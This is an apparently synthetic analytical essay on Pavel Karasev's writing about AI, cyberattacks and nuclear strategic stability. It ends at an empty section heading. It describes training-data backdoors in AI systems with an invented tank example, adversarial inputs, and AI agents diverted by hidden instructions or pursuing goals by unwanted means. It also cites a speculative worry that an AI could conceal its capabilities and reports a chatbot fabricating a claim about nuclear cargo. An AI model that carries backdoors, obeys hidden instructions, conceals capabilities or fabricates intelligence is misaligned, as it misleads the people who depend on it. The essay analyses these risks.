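# Pavel Karasev on military uses of artificial intelligence and strategic stability

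## Karasev's work and the ideas it starts from

Pavel Karasev is a Russian information security researcher who studies how states use computer networks against one another. In 2020 he extended that work to artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (Karasev, 2020), an article for the Moscow journal *Russia in Global Affairs*. The article examines how AI and cyberattacks affect strategic stability, a relationship between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons.

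This question is narrower than whether military AI is dangerous. A drone that picks its own targets can kill the wrong people without making nuclear war more likely, while image-sorting software can make it more likely if it helps one side find the other's missiles. Karasev mostly has such ordinary software in mind. The AI in his article, written more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, consists of image recognition, speech recognition and expert systems, each built for one strictly defined task.

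### Career and publications

Karasev was a postgraduate in world politics at Moscow State University when he wrote *Cyber Defense of Russia and the United States* (Karasev, 2013) for a conference there. It compares the two countries' concepts of cyber defense. The abstract opens with the idea, which recurs in his later work, that the more a country depends on information technology, the more ways others have to harm it.

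By 2020 Karasev was a senior researcher at IMEMO, the Russian Academy of Sciences' Primakov institute of world economy and international relations. In 2022 he gave two affiliations, IMEMO and the Center for Information Security Issues at Moscow State University. *Experts*, an undated directory from the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank, lists him as a research fellow at the university's Institute of Information Security Issues. That institute is the older of the two university bodies, so the entry may well be out of date. No dated source after 2022 confirms which posts he still holds.

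Karasev's affiliations matter for judging how independent his views are. According to a letter from the university's computing faculty on the creation of the center, the older institute had led the field at the university for almost twenty years, working closely with state agencies, private organizations and foreign partners. One of those partners was the EastWest Institute, an American organization that arranged talks between Russian and Western specialists. Its *Agreeing to Disagree* calls the Moscow institute "a leading think tank in this area". This praise comes from a partner, but it does show that Western specialists found the Russians worth talking to. The Russian Science Foundation, a state funder, paid for the 2020 article.

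None of this makes Karasev a government spokesman, and he disagrees with official Russian policy on at least one point. Several states, including Russia and the United States, refused to negotiate a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Karasev calls that refusal "a significant step backward".

His other work on AI concerns persuasion. In *Thomas Theorem, methodology of Information Operations and applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Karasev, Sokolov and Sharyapov (2021) examine campaigns to sway public opinion in other countries. The Thomas theorem, a maxim from sociology, holds that if people define a situation as real, it is real in its consequences. For example, a false rumor that a bank is failing can start a run that ruins it. Karasev and his co-authors treat the theorem as the theory behind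 information operations. They reconstruct the stages of such an operation from American doctrine and particular cases, and assess what AI changes for those who mount one and those who try to counter it.

*Evolution of National Approaches to Cyber Warfare* (Karasev, 2022) traces the doctrines and organizations that the leading military powers developed over twenty years for operations in computer networks, with the United States as the model case. Karasev also looks for ways to lower the risk of unintended escalation. A shorter piece from August 2021 covers the Biden administration's first steps in cyberspace policy.

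Karasev's subject then shifts to the internet, and in *Internet Governance* he maintains that the United States still has indirect control over its development and that the network may break up into regional ones. The article is undated but cites an American strategy document of March 2023. It also cites a piece he wrote for RIAC, "Digital colonialism vs Digital nonalignment", whose title suggests that it concerns the politics of technological dependence. Other references include a Russian defense ministry notice about digital communications for the missile forces and an American report on digital technology in nuclear modernization, so he was still following nuclear issues. But the 2020 article seems to be his only text devoted to AI and nuclear stability together.

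### What strategic stability means

Karasev takes his definition of strategic stability from a joint statement that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted in Washington on June 1, 1990. He reads it as their first agreement on what the term meant, which was a state of strategic relations that removes the incentives for a nuclear first strike. He considers this core idea still valid thirty years later.

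The definition is about incentives, and an invented example shows where they come from. Suppose two hostile states each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, each missile carries three warheads, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. Whichever state fires first can use 67 missiles to destroy all 100 of the other's, leaving it with 33 and the other with none. Both governments can work this out, and each knows that the other can. In a crisis, even a government that doesn't want war therefore has a reason to fire before it loses the chance.

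If one of them moves 20 of its missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find, a perfect attack on its remaining 80 silos still leaves it with 60 warheads at sea, enough to destroy the attacker's cities. It then has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. The attacker gains nothing worthwhile by going first, and the defender has less to fear from waiting. If both sides have such a force, the relationship is stable in the sense of 1990, even if they are hostile to each other. This is why the large nuclear powers spread their weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, known as the nuclear triad, and why anything that makes one leg of it easier to find matters so much to Karasev's argument.

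A state that fears losing its nuclear missiles in an attack can hide them, or it can adopt launch-on-warning, which means firing them after it detects an incoming attack but before that attack lands. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and the warning system uses some of that time, so leaders have only a few minutes to decide. Launch-on-warning protects silo-based missiles, which are otherwise easy targets, but a false alarm that leaders believe could start the war the posture is meant to deter. Karasev writes that Russia has adopted launch-on-warning. He compares it with two other concepts that a nuclear doctrine may contain, the first strike and the delayed second strike, in which a state rides out the attack and retaliates afterward. He wants any analysis of new technology to begin by asking which of these a country plans for, because the same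 sensor can make one posture more stable and another less stable.

All of them depend on nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications, computers and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. In both Russia and the United States, the warning part of the system has a layer in space and a layer on the ground. The system must carry a launch order reliably even while the country is under attack, and it must never allow an unauthorized launch. Any change that helps with one of these requirements, whether a new radio or AI, can hurt the other.

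Karasev describes a range of alternatives to the 1990 formula, some of which would revise the old concept of strategic stability and some of which would replace it. One example he gives is the joint statement on "global strategic stability" that Russia and China issued on June 25, 2016. In his account, the statement broadens the term from a military category that follows from the condition of nuclear arsenals to the whole state of international security.

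The wider definition makes it hard to test a claim that something threatens stability, because almost any unwelcome development counts as a threat if stability covers the full breadth of international security. Under the 1990 definition, one can ask whether a technology gives anyone a reason to fire first, and the answer can be no. Karasev mostly keeps to this older question, but parts of his article, such as his complaint about governments that publicly blame other states for cyberattacks, fit the newer definition better. Such a quarrel threatens stability in the narrow sense only if it changes someone's calculation about nuclear weapons, so it is worth checking whether the article shows that it does.

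### Information security and cybersecurity

A second difference in terminology matters just as much for what Karasev says about AI. The 2022 article describes two main approaches to security in the "ICT environment", his usual term for what Western texts call cyberspace (ICT stands for information and communications technologies). The United States and other Western countries focus on cybersecurity, which deals with threats to computers, networks and data. Russia, China and a number of other states focus on information security, which covers the same technical threats as well as those he calls "informational-humanitarian", meaning deliberate harmful influence on the minds of individuals and on society. Russian strategic planning documents do not use the prefix "cyber-", but Karasev uses it in the titles of both articles.

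In the broad view, information is something a state owns and has to guard. Russian specialists regard it as a "gold and foreign currency reserve", according to *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, a chapter from PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on security policy. This view leads to a broad definition of "information war" in a 2009 agreement of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the regional bloc in which Russia and China are the main powers. The definition covers both damage to information systems and mass psychological influence on a population to destabilize its society and state.

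Karasev thinks the two approaches have been drawing closer, and some evidence supports him. Britain's 2022 cyber strategy includes cognitive effects among the aims of offensive operations, and the French defense ministry lists disinformation under cyberattacks. American military doctrine has long included "information operations", which aim to influence or corrupt an adversary's decisions. But the 2016 German definition he quotes covers only breaches of the security of information systems, so the movement is uneven. The two sides have also tried to agree on terms. Between 2011 and 2013, the Moscow State University institute and the EastWest Institute jointly produced two publications of agreed terms. One definition from that collaboration describes cyberwar as the highest degree of conflict between states in cyberspace, in which they attack each other's cyber infrastructure as part of a military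 campaign. But the reports of the UN expert groups on the subject contain no agreed terms, and governments still have no common definition of cyberwar or of an armed attack in cyberspace.

He attributes the failure to a difference in the sides' approaches, not in their understanding of the threats. That seems too generous, because the sides disagreed about what the threats are. Western governments have long objected that a security concept that covers influence on minds can justify censorship, since it treats a foreign newspaper as the same kind of threat as a computer virus.

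The broad concept is useful, however, for writing about AI. An AI system is software, so an attacker can break into it like any other computer system. Because it also interprets the data it receives, an attacker can leave the code alone and feed it data that lead it to a wrong conclusion, much as a forged document misleads an intelligence officer. People trained to think of security as keeping intruders out may overlook this, but the Russian tradition already has a category for harm done through content. In 2020 Karasev made the connection explicit by grouping the deception of AI systems with the deception of human minds. Western computer scientists had already found, without any such doctrine, that AI systems can be deceived in this way, and he cites their experiments with altered images. His own contribution is to apply the idea to the people and machines that would have to judge whether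 a nuclear attack was under way.

### The plan of the 2020 article

Karasev found little he could use in official documents. The American nuclear policy review of 2018 warned that aging parts and new threats in space and cyberspace endangered the country's nuclear command system. According to a Russian document of 2013, the military and political use of information and communication technologies "poses a threat to international peace, security and strategic stability". Karasev could not tell whether either statement was meant to cover AI.

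Researchers had gone further, but they had studied the topics separately. Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis had written about the cybersecurity of nuclear systems, Mark Fitzpatrick about AI in command and control, and Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer about autonomous weapons. Karasev set out to examine these topics together. His article draws on public documents and other people's studies, without an experiment or formal model. Because no state had a record of using the new technologies in nuclear command, he concedes that any assessment of their impact "can only be hypothetical".

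He divides the problem into what he calls facets and begins with the direct effect of AI and other new technologies on nuclear forces. He considers whether these technologies make the weapons easier or harder to destroy, and how that changes the incentive for a first strike. Here he assumes that the technology works as its builders intend. He then drops that assumption and discusses cyberattacks, attacks through misleading data, and unexplained faults, which he expects to become more likely as systems grow larger and more complex.

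He then discusses the properties of the ICT environment. Attackers there operate across borders and hide their origin, so a government may not know who has attacked it. The components of a cyber weapon, such as software flaws that the manufacturer has not yet discovered, are easy to obtain, and the possible attackers include small states and criminal groups that take no part in nuclear diplomacy. The article ends with international efforts to contain these threats, above all the UN groups of governmental experts, and with what Russia and the United States might still do bilaterally.

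## How AI could strengthen or weaken nuclear deterrence

Karasev concludes that AI has an "equally great potential to either strengthen or degrade strategic stability". He writes that it could give a nuclear power a reason to strike first or keep one from launching by mistake, and that the outcome depends heavily on the scenario. Both effects come from AI's ability to extract useful information from large amounts of raw sensor data. A navy that uses this ability to look for enemy submarines threatens the weapons that guarantee retaliation, but it may also help a warning center watching for enemy missiles avoid a false alarm.

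### Finding the weapons that are meant to survive

Submarines guarantee retaliation only while the enemy cannot find them. Karasev mentions a theory that autonomous sea drones could detect them. If they could, fewer weapons would be sure to survive an attack, and both sides would have more reason to fire first.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), an American political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes how a navy might use AI to find submarines. It could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines have to cross, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use algorithms to choose where to search next. The US Office of Naval Research has already run a project, Task Force Ocean, to build ocean datasets and train software to outperform humans at tracking.

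An invented example, not from Karasev, shows how much the quality of detection matters. Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea and its enemy has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%. If better sensors raise the chance for each submarine sevenfold, to 70%, the chance of finding all four rises about 2,400-fold, to 24%.

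Even then, an attack would have a one in four chance of destroying every submarine at sea. A rational attacker would still hold back, because one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. But that risk may be enough to make the defender prepare its other missiles to launch more quickly.

Assuming that each submarine would be found independently also understates the risk to the defender. Submarines of one class tend to make the same noises, so a method that finds one will probably find the others, and the chance of losing all four could then approach 70%. If a country has only one submarine on patrol, there are no further probabilities to multiply, so its chance of losing the whole patrol is the chance of losing that submarine.

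After finding a submarine, an attacker would still have to track all of them at once and sink them before they fire. Horowitz doubts that drones will make the oceans transparent enough for this. A drone following a submarine must stay quiet and operate for a long time on the little power a small hull can carry, and radio barely works underwater. The attacker would also need a very large number of sensors. Mobile missile launchers on land pose a similar problem, because a launcher can drive away after a drone sees it and before a missile arrives. Better software helps with only part of this, and the rest depends on batteries, electronics and physics. Horowitz concedes that the danger grows if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume.

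Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, come to a similar view in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). They expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, and smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, to become more vulnerable. This limits Karasev's argument about Russia and the United States, the case he most wants to apply it to, but the argument still applies in part because governments act on what they believe about their forces. SIPRI thinks China is probably building up its nuclear arsenal partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which SIPRI expects to become more autonomous.

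Karasev's other destabilizing case is a precise, AI-guided hypersonic missile that can survive enemy defenses. Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. He thinks such a weapon would probably upset the strategic balance, and that a country attacked with it might have an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The reasoning seems to be that an accurate enough conventional missile can destroy targets that used to require a nuclear one, including nuclear forces.

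His IMEMO colleague Stefanovich (2025) takes a more favorable view of these missiles in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*. He argues that Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far been more stabilizing than not, and that non-nuclear ones let a country at war put off using nuclear weapons. In an earlier article for RIAC, he explained that AI has a role in hypersonic gliders because steering them from outside during flight is extremely difficult, so the guidance has to be on board. He expected such improvements to strengthen stability because they help missiles get through defenses, which assures retaliation.

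That argument works for a missile that can be used only to retaliate. A missile that can get through defenses and hit a small target can also destroy a silo in a first strike, and the targeted country can't know which use its owner intends. Stefanovich partly concedes this when he warns that the United States may end up with far more hypersonic weapons than Russia, which he says could further destabilize relations. Karasev's fear therefore seems well founded, though it has more to do with accuracy and speed than with AI itself.

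### Fewer false alarms, and more belief in them

Karasev's argument that AI could be stabilizing applies to countries with a launch-on-warning posture, where a false alarm could start a war. He argues that better analysis of sensor data would lower the risk of a mistaken launch, and that expert systems could ease the time pressure by processing more information faster.

This is plausible, but fewer false alarms do not necessarily mean fewer mistaken launches, as another invented example, again not Karasev's, illustrates. Suppose that one in every 1,000 episodes a warning system judges is a real attack. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless episodes. An AI upgrade then cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%.

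| Per 100,000 episodes | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that raise an alarm | 99 | 99 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 100 |
| Chance that a given alarm is real | about 9% | about 50% |

The upgrade removes nine in ten false alarms, so leaders would be right to find each remaining alarm much more believable. Suppose they would launch only if they thought an attack at least 40% likely. Every alarm from the new system would be enough to persuade them, including about 100 false ones, whereas no alarm from the old system would be enough on its own. The upgrade could therefore increase the number of mistaken launches.

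How serious this is depends on how common real attacks are, and one in 1,000 is far too high for peacetime. At one in a million, only about 0.1% of even the upgraded system's alarms would be real, and a leader who understood the figures would still wait. In a crisis, however, when a mistake would be hardest to undo, leaders have good reason to think an attack is more likely, so they will believe an alarm most readily.

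People also tend to trust machines more than their reliability justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

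The best-known false alarm, in 1983, ended well because Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch, didn't trust the system. The warning equipment showed an American missile attack, and he reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might leave that judgment to the machine. He suggests that slightly too much distrust of a good algorithm could be useful in this one job, as a hedge against automation bias.

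The upgrade's figures would also be hard to verify. Engineers can estimate a warning algorithm's false-alarm rate by testing it on years of harmless events. But nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so they would have to train it to recognize one from simulations, and its detection rate would be largely guesswork. This also leaves out enemies who try to deceive the system.

Karasev hopes AI will speed up analysis, but he also quotes Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, who grant that speed helps on the battlefield but argue that, when strategic stability is at stake, "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing". He calls this conclusion interesting but doesn't discuss it further. The two ideas are compatible if faster software gives people more time to decide. Horowitz argues that if software recognizes a launch sooner, a leader regains some time for deliberate thought. But a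 government could just as easily respond to the earlier warning by launching sooner, and Karasev doesn't say what would prevent this.

### Whether the two effects balance

None of the later work supports the word "equally". Stefanovich agrees with Karasev that nobody can class a new technology as strictly stabilizing or destabilizing, since much depends on how a state uses it. He adds that rivals respond to almost any new system, often because they see it as an attempt to gain a one-sided advantage. This is a reason to expect that good intentions won't matter much, but it isn't evidence of how large the effects are.

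Zatsepina (2026), who studies Russian nuclear policy at Liverpool John Moores University, thinks the harm clearly outweighs the benefit. In *Waltzing into uncertainty* she reviews the proposed stabilizing uses of AI, from better threat detection to help with diplomacy and arms control verification. She argues that they all need transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. Her argument is convincing for verification, where both sides have to accept the AI's findings, but weaker for the use Karasev has in mind, because Russia can improve its own analysis of radar data without anyone's trust or permission.

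Horowitz finds logical arguments on both sides of whether AI would strengthen or weaken deterrence, but no empirical evidence to settle the question, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is too new. He expects the danger to change over time, because people first trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. The first period is the most dangerous for a warning system.

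He also thinks a country's choices will depend on how confident it is in its second-strike capability. A confident country has little reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces, but one that fears losing its weapons, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation tempting. If he is right, Karasev's two effects are connected and won't simply cancel out. A country whose submarines become easier to find has to rely more on quick warning and quick launch, so better detection makes every error in early warning more dangerous.

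### Decision support and the war in Iran

Most of Karasev's discussion concerns technology inside nuclear forces or aimed directly at them. SIPRI's main addition is that AI in ordinary military systems can also lead to nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer examine decision-support systems, software that organizes information for commanders, predicts events or recommends actions. These systems can predict where a ballistic missile will land, because physics determines it, but they are much less reliable at inferring an enemy's intentions. In war-game simulations that Zatsepina cites, AI agents tended to escalate and sometimes started a nuclear war, although she notes that such experiments are limited and stylized.

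Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment, which makes misreadings more likely. The same American satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An AI-assisted strike on such a system could look like the start of a nuclear attack even if the attacker did not intend one.

Karasev and SIPRI differ most over launch-on-warning. Karasev sees it as the posture under which AI can do some good, because he focuses on the warning system itself. SIPRI focuses on the war around that system and so considers AI especially dangerous under this posture. If AI speeds up conventional fighting, leaders have less time to understand what is happening, and forces that can launch within minutes leave the least room for error. China and India usually store their warheads apart from their launchers, and the resulting delay might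 expose a mistake.

Stefanovich saw part of this problem in his RIAC article. He worried that humans would formally stay in charge while officers based their whole view of a situation on a machine's conclusions. By 2025 he could point to numerous cases of people approving an AI-assisted system's suggestions, including Israel's use of the Lavender software to designate targets in Gaza.

In 2020 Karasev wrote that there were "almost no specific examples" of military AI and no serious evidence that it would be as effective as its supporters expected. The first claim is out of date. The United States used the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir, when it and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

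On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, at least 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays what officials told Bloomberg about them. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had apparently separated the school from the neighboring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven took in the old entry and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it remains unclear why. The system had cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes.

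Palantir denies that its software was at fault, saying that there is no evidence for this and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. That may well be true, but it is not reassuring, because if the software worked as intended, the error came from wrong data, too little time and users who assumed that the machine was checking, which is a form of automation bias. Staff cuts made matters worse by reducing the US Central Command team that worked to prevent civilian harm from ten people to one. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

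The second half of Karasev's remark has held up better. Maven clearly made targeting faster, but *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that it made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The speed did not win the war either. By July the American commander was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still fighting in late November.

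Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war tests Karasev's argument about first strikes only indirectly, but it is relevant to whether AI could help disarm a nuclear power. Maven's speed suggests that software could process targets quickly enough for a very large attack. But the error at Minab involved a building that had stood in the same place for years, and the database entry for a mobile missile launcher can be out of date within an hour.

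A smaller incident comes closer to what SIPRI fears. Torpey reports that an American special operations analyst consulted a chatbot, which produced a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. No nuclear system was involved, but an ordinary software error almost caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

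## How attacks on data and networks could cause escalation

Nobody planted the false claim about the Chinese-flagged ship, but Karasev also worries that an enemy could break into a military computer system or feed it data that lead it to a wrong conclusion. He thinks armed forces expose themselves to both dangers as they adopt AI, and that in a nuclear crisis they may have no time to notice the deception.

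### Weak AI and levels of autonomy

Karasev calls the single-task software of 2020 "weak" AI, in contrast to "strong" AI, which would have something like self-awareness. A weak system doesn't set its own goals and may be unable to detect its own mistakes. Karasev writes that its performance depends on an accurate model of the process it simulates, plenty of data and computing power. For early warning, data are the hardest of these to obtain because there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack.

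He also uses a US Defense Department classification of weapons by their level of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A fully autonomous weapon needs no operator after activation. Karasev expects greater autonomy to reduce human error but add errors in how machines receive, process and interpret data. He applies this to nuclear command and control as well as to weapons.

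The classification is a poor measure of the danger Karasev describes, because it is based on who selects the target, not on where that person's information came from. If an officer aims a missile at a building that Maven recommended, the missile counts as semi-autonomous, the lowest level, even if the officer knows only what the screen shows about the building. Bad data can do as much harm in that case as in a fully autonomous weapon.

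Karasev's description of weak AI is out of date now that a single general-purpose model can interpret images, write software, search the internet and work for hours toward a goal described in ordinary language. His account of AI's weaknesses holds up better. AI agents still depend on data that others can corrupt, and they take in far more of it, so instructions hidden in a web page or an email may divert them from their task. They can also fail in a way he didn't consider, by pursuing an assigned goal through means their users never wanted.

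A program that only sorts radar signals could contribute to a nuclear war if someone caused it to misclassify them at the wrong moment. Some Russian specialists now also worry about much more capable systems. In PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025), an account of a seminar, Yulia Tseshkovskaya of the center's advisory board warns that a system could surpass human intelligence and conceal the fact. That is speculation, and Karasev's argument doesn't depend on it.

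### Deceiving machines and people

Karasev calls tools that deceive people and AI systems "cognitive attack weapons". They feed their targets data meant to distort their conclusions, so ordinary computer security is not enough to stop such attacks.

One form of attack corrupts the data from which an AI system learns. Karasev writes of a "cognitive bomb", a hidden response that stays dormant until a particular pattern appears in the system's input. As an invented example, suppose someone adds pictures of tanks with a certain symbol to a training set and labels them "truck". The trained system still recognizes ordinary tanks and passes its tests, because the testers don't know about the symbol. Its owner discovers the flaw only when the enemy paints the symbol on real tanks and the system identifies them as trucks.

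The other form of attack targets a system that has already been trained. An attacker who understands its algorithms and their limits can prepare an input that the system will misread. Karasev cites experiments in which tiny changes to a picture completely changed the output of image-recognition software. Doing the same to a nuclear warning system would be much harder. Researchers usually control the whole picture and can try as often as they like, but an enemy would have to fool a secret algorithm through a satellite or radar it doesn't control, probably on the first attempt.

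The idea of using the same methods against people and machines is older than Karasev's article. *Reflexive Control in Russia*, by the American analyst T. L. Thomas, describes a long-standing Russian theory of how to give an opponent specially prepared information so that the opponent "voluntarily" makes the decision one wants. The theory covers both human and machine decision-makers. It also assumes that the attacker has a definite aim, which is useful because Karasev says little about why anyone would want a nuclear power to believe it was under attack. A third party might hope to start a war between two others, but the nuclear power's main enemy would risk its own destruction by faking an attack, and has a better reason to hide a real one.

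The 2021 paper by Karasev and colleagues on the Thomas theorem and information operations deals with human targets. Karasev explained how he thinks such operations work in an English-language article for Modern Diplomacy, *Content in New Media as an instrument of interfering* (2019). First, the planners use every available media channel to replace what people know about a situation with a version that suits the planners. People then accept whatever policy follows from that version, such as an invasion, while the planners supply fresh material to keep them interested. He recommends that the defender spot the early signs of a campaign and expose its aims before the new version takes hold.

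Karasev's examples weaken his theory. They include Colin Powell's 2003 presentation on Iraqi weapons and the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in England. Iraq turned out not to have the weapons Powell described, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that poisoned Skripal. Governments publicize both real and invented events, and Karasev's two phases would look much the same in either case.

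The 2021 paper, which also considers AI, cites a 2019 news story about a text generator that its makers thought might be too dangerous to release, and material on Avalanche, a Russian program for monitoring the internet. Text generators would help a campaign most by constantly supplying new material, and monitoring would help a defender detect a campaign early. Neither would directly affect a launch decision, because public opinion takes days or weeks to shift and a warning center has only minutes. But a campaign could matter indirectly if it persuaded leaders beforehand to expect an attack, making them more likely to believe a false alarm.

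### Breaking into nuclear systems

In what Karasev calls a "hybrid" attack, intruders enter a military network and alter or replace the data that reach an operator. The operator, or an AI system advising the operator, then misjudges the situation and takes the wrong action. Someone might discover the deception by checking the data against another source, but launch-on-warning leaves little time to do so.

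Deliberate attacks also undermine a protection that works well against accidents. Suppose that a country's satellites and its radars each show a false attack once in 1,000 episodes, for unrelated reasons. They will both be wrong together only once in a million, so an officer who insists on seeing the attack on both is very safe. But if one program combines the two sets of data for display, an intruder who controls that program can make them agree whenever it suits him. (The figures are invented, and Karasev doesn't make this calculation.)

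Karasev's most important real example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear program and became public in 2010. It reached facilities with no internet connection, possibly on a storage device that an employee brought in. Karasev uses it to show that isolation doesn't guarantee safety. He could have made more of the example, because Stuxnet also showed the plant's operators normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges. He fears this kind of deception, though Stuxnet used it to conceal an attack rather than simulate one.

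Karasev also cites a 2017 study by Stanislav Abaimov and Paul Ingram of Britain's Trident nuclear missile submarines, which use a modified version of the commercial operating system Windows XP. British officials answered that a submarine at sea is cut off from outside networks, but Abaimov and Ingram pointed out that some attacks need no connection, such as tampering with a system during maintenance. Third, Karasev cites a 2018 report in which the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, found critical vulnerabilities in almost all the major weapon programs that underwent operational testing between 2012 and 2017. Officials told *The New York Times* that the programs included a new missile submarine and the planned replacement for America's land-based nuclear missiles.

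Karasev thinks older systems have some protection because they use unusual designs, stay off public networks and contain few modern parts in which someone could have hidden a back door. In support, he cites a 2016 report by the same agency for the claim that the Pentagon's systems, including those that control nuclear missiles, are 53 years old on average. He misreads the report, which gives 53 years as the age of a single system, the Strategic Automated Command and Control System. That system helps coordinate American nuclear forces and at the time still used eight-inch floppy disks. The error has little effect on his argument, since the system is part of nuclear command and he is right that modernization removes the protection older systems have. He says Russia's missile forces planned to switch completely to digital communications by 2020.

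All this shows that intruders could get into some nuclear-related systems, but not that they could control the data a warning center receives, which would require much more knowledge and access. Karasev admits that secrecy makes the overall threat hard to assess. A flaw that testers find in a submarine under development may also be fixed before the submarine goes to sea.

An intrusion might also be dangerous without deceiving anyone. In *Cyberweapons*, the Russian military analyst Vassily Kashin (2019) argues that a successful first cyberattack could cause panic, and that the victim might strike back for fear of soon losing control of its forces. This is a more direct route to nuclear war than Karasev's, which requires the attacker to create a believable false picture. Here the victim only has to discover the intruder during a crisis and wonder what else is broken. Kashin also expects the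 search for insiders who could plant cyberweapons to cause regular bouts of excessive suspicion among the major powers.

### Slow attribution and cheap tools

A government that discovers a cyberattack has to establish who carried it out (attribution). Karasev argues that existing technical means can't do this quickly and accurately, since an attack can come from anywhere with an internet connection. This allows "false flag" attacks, in which the attacker leaves signs that point to someone else. He thinks they could cause unintended escalation in a crisis, or if they hit places such as dams and nuclear power plants.

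Karasev is especially concerned about criminals and small states, which can buy newly discovered software flaws and hire people to exploit them. He thinks export controls do little to prevent this. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate such controls, added intrusion software to its lists in 2013 but made exceptions in 2017 for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. He thinks these exceptions open a half-legal path for cyber weapons to spread. They also let researchers in different countries tell one another about flaws so they can be fixed, but he doesn't weigh this benefit against the risk.

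Karasev cites an estimate by specialists at the security company Kaspersky Lab that Stuxnet cost $100 million to develop, and he acknowledges that a very powerful attack needs a team of experts, long preparation and models of the specific target. These requirements cast doubt on his remark that "it seems that even a small country can become a great cyber power." A small state could perhaps afford such an attack, but few criminal groups could.

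Cheap tools are better suited to false-flag operations than to use against isolated nuclear command systems, which are hard to attack. An attacker who only wants two nuclear powers to blame each other can choose a poorly defended target.

### What has restrained escalation

Governments have faced a huge number of cyberattacks without going to war over them. In a 2019 article for RIAC, Karasev reports that Russia's national detection system recorded 2.4 billion attacks on critical infrastructure in 2017 and 4 billion in 2018. Most of these must have been automated probes, and a Russian official said that most were attempts to steal information. By 2022 Karasev accepted that cyberattacks had not yet led to significant escalation, especially in the military sphere, and gave two reasons.

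Karasev treats the difficulty of attribution as a restraint on escalation. His reasoning seems to be that a government that isn't sure who attacked it hesitates to retaliate, because it might hit the wrong country. In 2020 he had treated this difficulty as a danger. The two views can be reconciled if the effect of doubt depends on how much time a government has. Doubt encourages it to wait when waiting is safe, but under launch-on-warning it may believe that it will lose its missiles if it waits. Automation could also remove the pause before retaliation, and Karasev singles out automatic retaliatory hacking as a risk. States have begun to invest in autonomous cyber capabilities for defense and attack, according to a 2024 article in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*.

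His other reason is deterrence. The main powers indicate what damage they won't tolerate, as NATO did in June 2021 when its members agreed that the cumulative effect of serious cyberattacks might in some circumstances amount to an armed attack. The wording doesn't specify those circumstances, perhaps on purpose. A UN definition that SIPRI quotes is similarly unclear. It describes cyberwarfare as disruption of critical infrastructure that amounts to an armed attack, but doesn't specify which disruption does. An attacker could therefore cross the threshold without meaning to.

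Karasev's 2022 article also lists factors that work against these restraints: the lack of binding rules, the spread of cyber weapons, and a belief in some military circles that such weapons are precise enough to spare civilians. He cites Stuxnet, which spread far beyond its intended target, as a counterexample to that belief. In his view, the most serious factor is that some states, above all the United States, now intend to use their cyber capabilities more actively despite the risks.

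### American operations and persistent engagement

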